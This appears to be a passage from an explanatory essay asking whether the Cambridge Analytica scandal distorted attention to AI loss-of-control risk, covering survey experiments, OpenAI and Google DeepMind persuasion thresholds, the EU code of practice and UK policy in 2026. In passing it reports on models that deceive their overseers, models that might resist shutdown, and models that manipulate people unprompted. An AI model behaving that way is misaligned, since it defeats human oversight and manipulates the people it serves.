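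Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about AI's present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three experiments run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was split between the United States and Britain.

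The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. The second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, the third read about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

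The table compares the group that read about threats to humanity with the group that read nothing. The third experiment repeated the questions from the first two.

| What people rated | Scale | Change in the first experiment to ask | Change in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant) |
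| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

"Not significant" here means not significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if all of them were false, about three would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

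The fourth row shows the only sign of distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact, but this did not happen again in a larger sample. In every group, people worried more about present harms than about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

In the first two rows, reading five headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of what AI can do by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, it also raised ratings of abilities the headlines were not about. This is some of the best available evidence that news coverage can change beliefs about AI's capabilities. No survey measured those beliefs both before and after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. As the researchers realised, their question mixed likelihood with capability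 by asking how likely AI was to cause a harm "or be capable of causing" it. They also measured beliefs straight after the reading, so the effect may not have lasted.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether attention to a future harm crowds out attention to present ones. People who say that Cambridge Analytica distorted attention to advanced AI are claiming the reverse, that a present harm crowded out a future one. The study's result makes crowding out in general a little less plausible, but it can't settle what happened in 2018.

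The more direct evidence points towards spill-over. When Jungherr and colleagues told Americans about fake campaign videos, more of them supported a temporary ban on powerful AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced a lasting public movement, and that concern about AI rises more in response to messages about nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They work for campaigning and policy organisations and were asking which messages move people, not whether people's concern was about the right risk. A person who supports a ban because of fake videos may have no opinion about loss of control.

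Ratings also cannot show how institutions divide their time. A person can rate ten problems as very important at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends a year on Facebook has a year less for other subjects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's work, treating their result as evidence against simple distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The British committee did spend about 18 months on disinformation and Facebook, but hardly any legislature in 2018 would otherwise have spent that time on loss of control over AI.

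### Did the debunking teach people to ignore warnings?

The remaining argument for distortion is that the scandals taught people to discount later warnings. People had heard that a computer program could control voters, and then a regulator reported that the program was ordinary. When researchers later said that AI might escape human control, people could remember the earlier story and dismiss the new warning.

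A calculation shows how this could be rational. Suppose a reader thinks a source is equally likely to be good, with warnings that are right 80% of the time, or bad, with warnings that are right 20% of the time. The reader should give its first warning a 50% chance of being right. If that warning turns out to be false, the chance that the source is good falls to 20%, and the chance that its next warning is right falls to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%.

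False alarms sometimes have this effect. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with a history of false tornado warnings. Other studies have found little effect, including one of people on the American coast who had been ordered to evacuate before hurricanes that missed them.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the truth about Cambridge Analytica had this effect on beliefs about AI, and there are good reasons to doubt that it did. The debunking reached far fewer people than the scandal, and polling has since found most Americans worried about AI and elections. The calculation also applies only when the warnings come from the same source or one like it. In 2017 most of the warnings came from journalists who were relying on a salesman. Warnings about loss of control come largely from people who build and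 test AI systems, so an earlier mistake by journalists is weak evidence against them. (A reader who lumps them all together as "people who are frightened of AI" would still discount both.)

The debunking may have done some good among researchers. Ben Tappin and David Rand measured how much microtargeting adds to political advertising, and both then worked on the large experiments with chatbots. They insisted on control groups there too, and this time they found substantial effects. People who had learned only that fears about persuasive technology were overblown would have been wrong about chatbots.

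### Persuasion in the AI companies' rules

Since 2023, the leading AI companies have published frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. If the scandals had a lasting influence on how these companies think about frontier AI, it should be easiest to find in their rules on persuasion.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, persuasion, and models that act on their own. It rated persuasion by comparing a model with human persuaders.

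| Level | How persuasive the model's content is |
|---|---|
| Low | About as persuasive as a low-quality article |
| Medium | About as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source |
| High | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI said it would not release a model that still rated high or critical on any of four risks, including persuasion, after safety measures, and would stop developing one that still rated critical. In August 2024 it rated GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion.

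OpenAI thought that a model at the critical level would be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". Journalists had used similar language about Cambridge Analytica in 2017, but its software generated no text, so it would not have been rated. The high level is hard to apply because nobody knows how to measure a "country-wide change agent". An AI that beats champion debaters is more persuasive than a typical opinion piece, but its effects in experiments have mostly faded within months. A politician who changes a country usually has allies, a party and years to do it.

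OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. Its revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that improves itself. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to repair. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the challenges it poses needed solutions across society.

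OpenAI did not say which of the criteria persuasion fails, but "severe" is the most obvious candidate. A stolen election would not necessarily kill anyone, and the damage would be hard to price. That is a weakness in the definition, because a government with the wrong leader can do severe harm for years. Persuasion also has trouble meeting the requirement that a risk be new, because people have always tried to sway elections. It could fail either criterion even if it were powerful, so the decision is poor evidence that OpenAI had learned from the debunking of Cambridge Analytica.

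OpenAI still addresses persuasion by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations. It also kept some related dangers on a separate list for further research, including models that deceive the people or systems overseeing them and models that trick people as part of a long attack. These dangers are closer to loss of control than to election propaganda, because the model might need to fool only one engineer.

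Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. In the same article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests on models after further training. His complaint was not about persuasion, but it applies there because further training can make a small model much more persuasive.

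European regulators took the opposite view three months later. In July 2025 the EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires makers of the most capable models to assess four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, and mentions harm to democratic processes.

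By signing the code, OpenAI agreed to assess for Europe a risk that it had just dropped from its own framework. "Personalised targeting" is the part that sounds most like Cambridge Analytica, although the code doesn't mention the firm. It is also the part the chatbot experiments support least.

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. In September 2025 it added a level for harmful manipulation. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), this level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. The headline was about another part of the update, on models that might resist shutdown. The new version therefore addressed both the 2018 fear of manipulation and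 this newer one.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists manipulation as a form of misuse, alongside cyber attacks and weapons, and has a separate part for misalignment and for AI that speeds up AI research. In the misuse category, as in the Cambridge Analytica story, the culprit is a person using a tool.

The division is less clear in the company's experiments. In a study announced in March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) measured people's attitudes, randomly assigned them to a comparison without AI or to a model steered towards manipulation, explicitly or not, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour again. The researchers recorded how well manipulation worked and how readily the model used it. If a model manipulates people when nobody has explicitly asked it to, the problem is partly misalignment. The company still calls its manipulation level "exploratory", which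 is fair because scientists know far less about dangerous persuasion than about dangerous viruses.

### Loss of control in 2026

British politics has become more concerned about more powerful AI, which suggests that the scandals did not crowd out that concern. In early 2024 a House of Lords committee said that fears about threats to human existence were exaggerated and must not distract from more immediate problems, as reported in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee added that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. Less than three years later, the Prime Minister was describing a threat to human control as urgent.

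The change was clear by September 2026, when Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger said there was a more than 10% chance that AI could threaten humanity's existence within ten years. Prime Minister Andy Burnham then faced questions in the Commons about the dangers of AI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. He had already given the minister for AI safety a seat at the Cabinet table.

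On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that he feared a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction, in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 with four guardrails: AI does what people want and they can step in when it goes wrong, developers are open about risks, independent experts can check their work, and AI is used for good and kept away from bad actors. The UK's AI Security Institute had told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls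 for global action* (2026).

None of the guardrails mentions elections or persuasion, though the fourth would cover another Cambridge Analytica. The people Burnham consulted before he spoke included Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 report on malicious use and is now chief executive of Anthropic.

This is strong evidence that scandals about data and elections did not permanently crowd out concern about loss of control. It is weaker evidence that they didn't delay it. Governments might have begun testing powerful models before 2023 if they had spent less time dealing with Facebook, but in 2018 there was little to test. Burnham says the speed at which models have improved drew his attention, and it probably would have done so whatever had happened in 2016.

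He also used a present harm to support his warning about a future one. A week earlier, somebody had attacked the computers of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits. The Prime Minister's Office said that investigations were continuing, but that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had enabled it. A photo caption in The Straits Times said there was "evidence" that AI had assisted. This claim is more plausible than those made about Cambridge Analytica in 2017, because tests have shown that current models can break into computer systems. But people again attributed the events to AI before investigators had reported.
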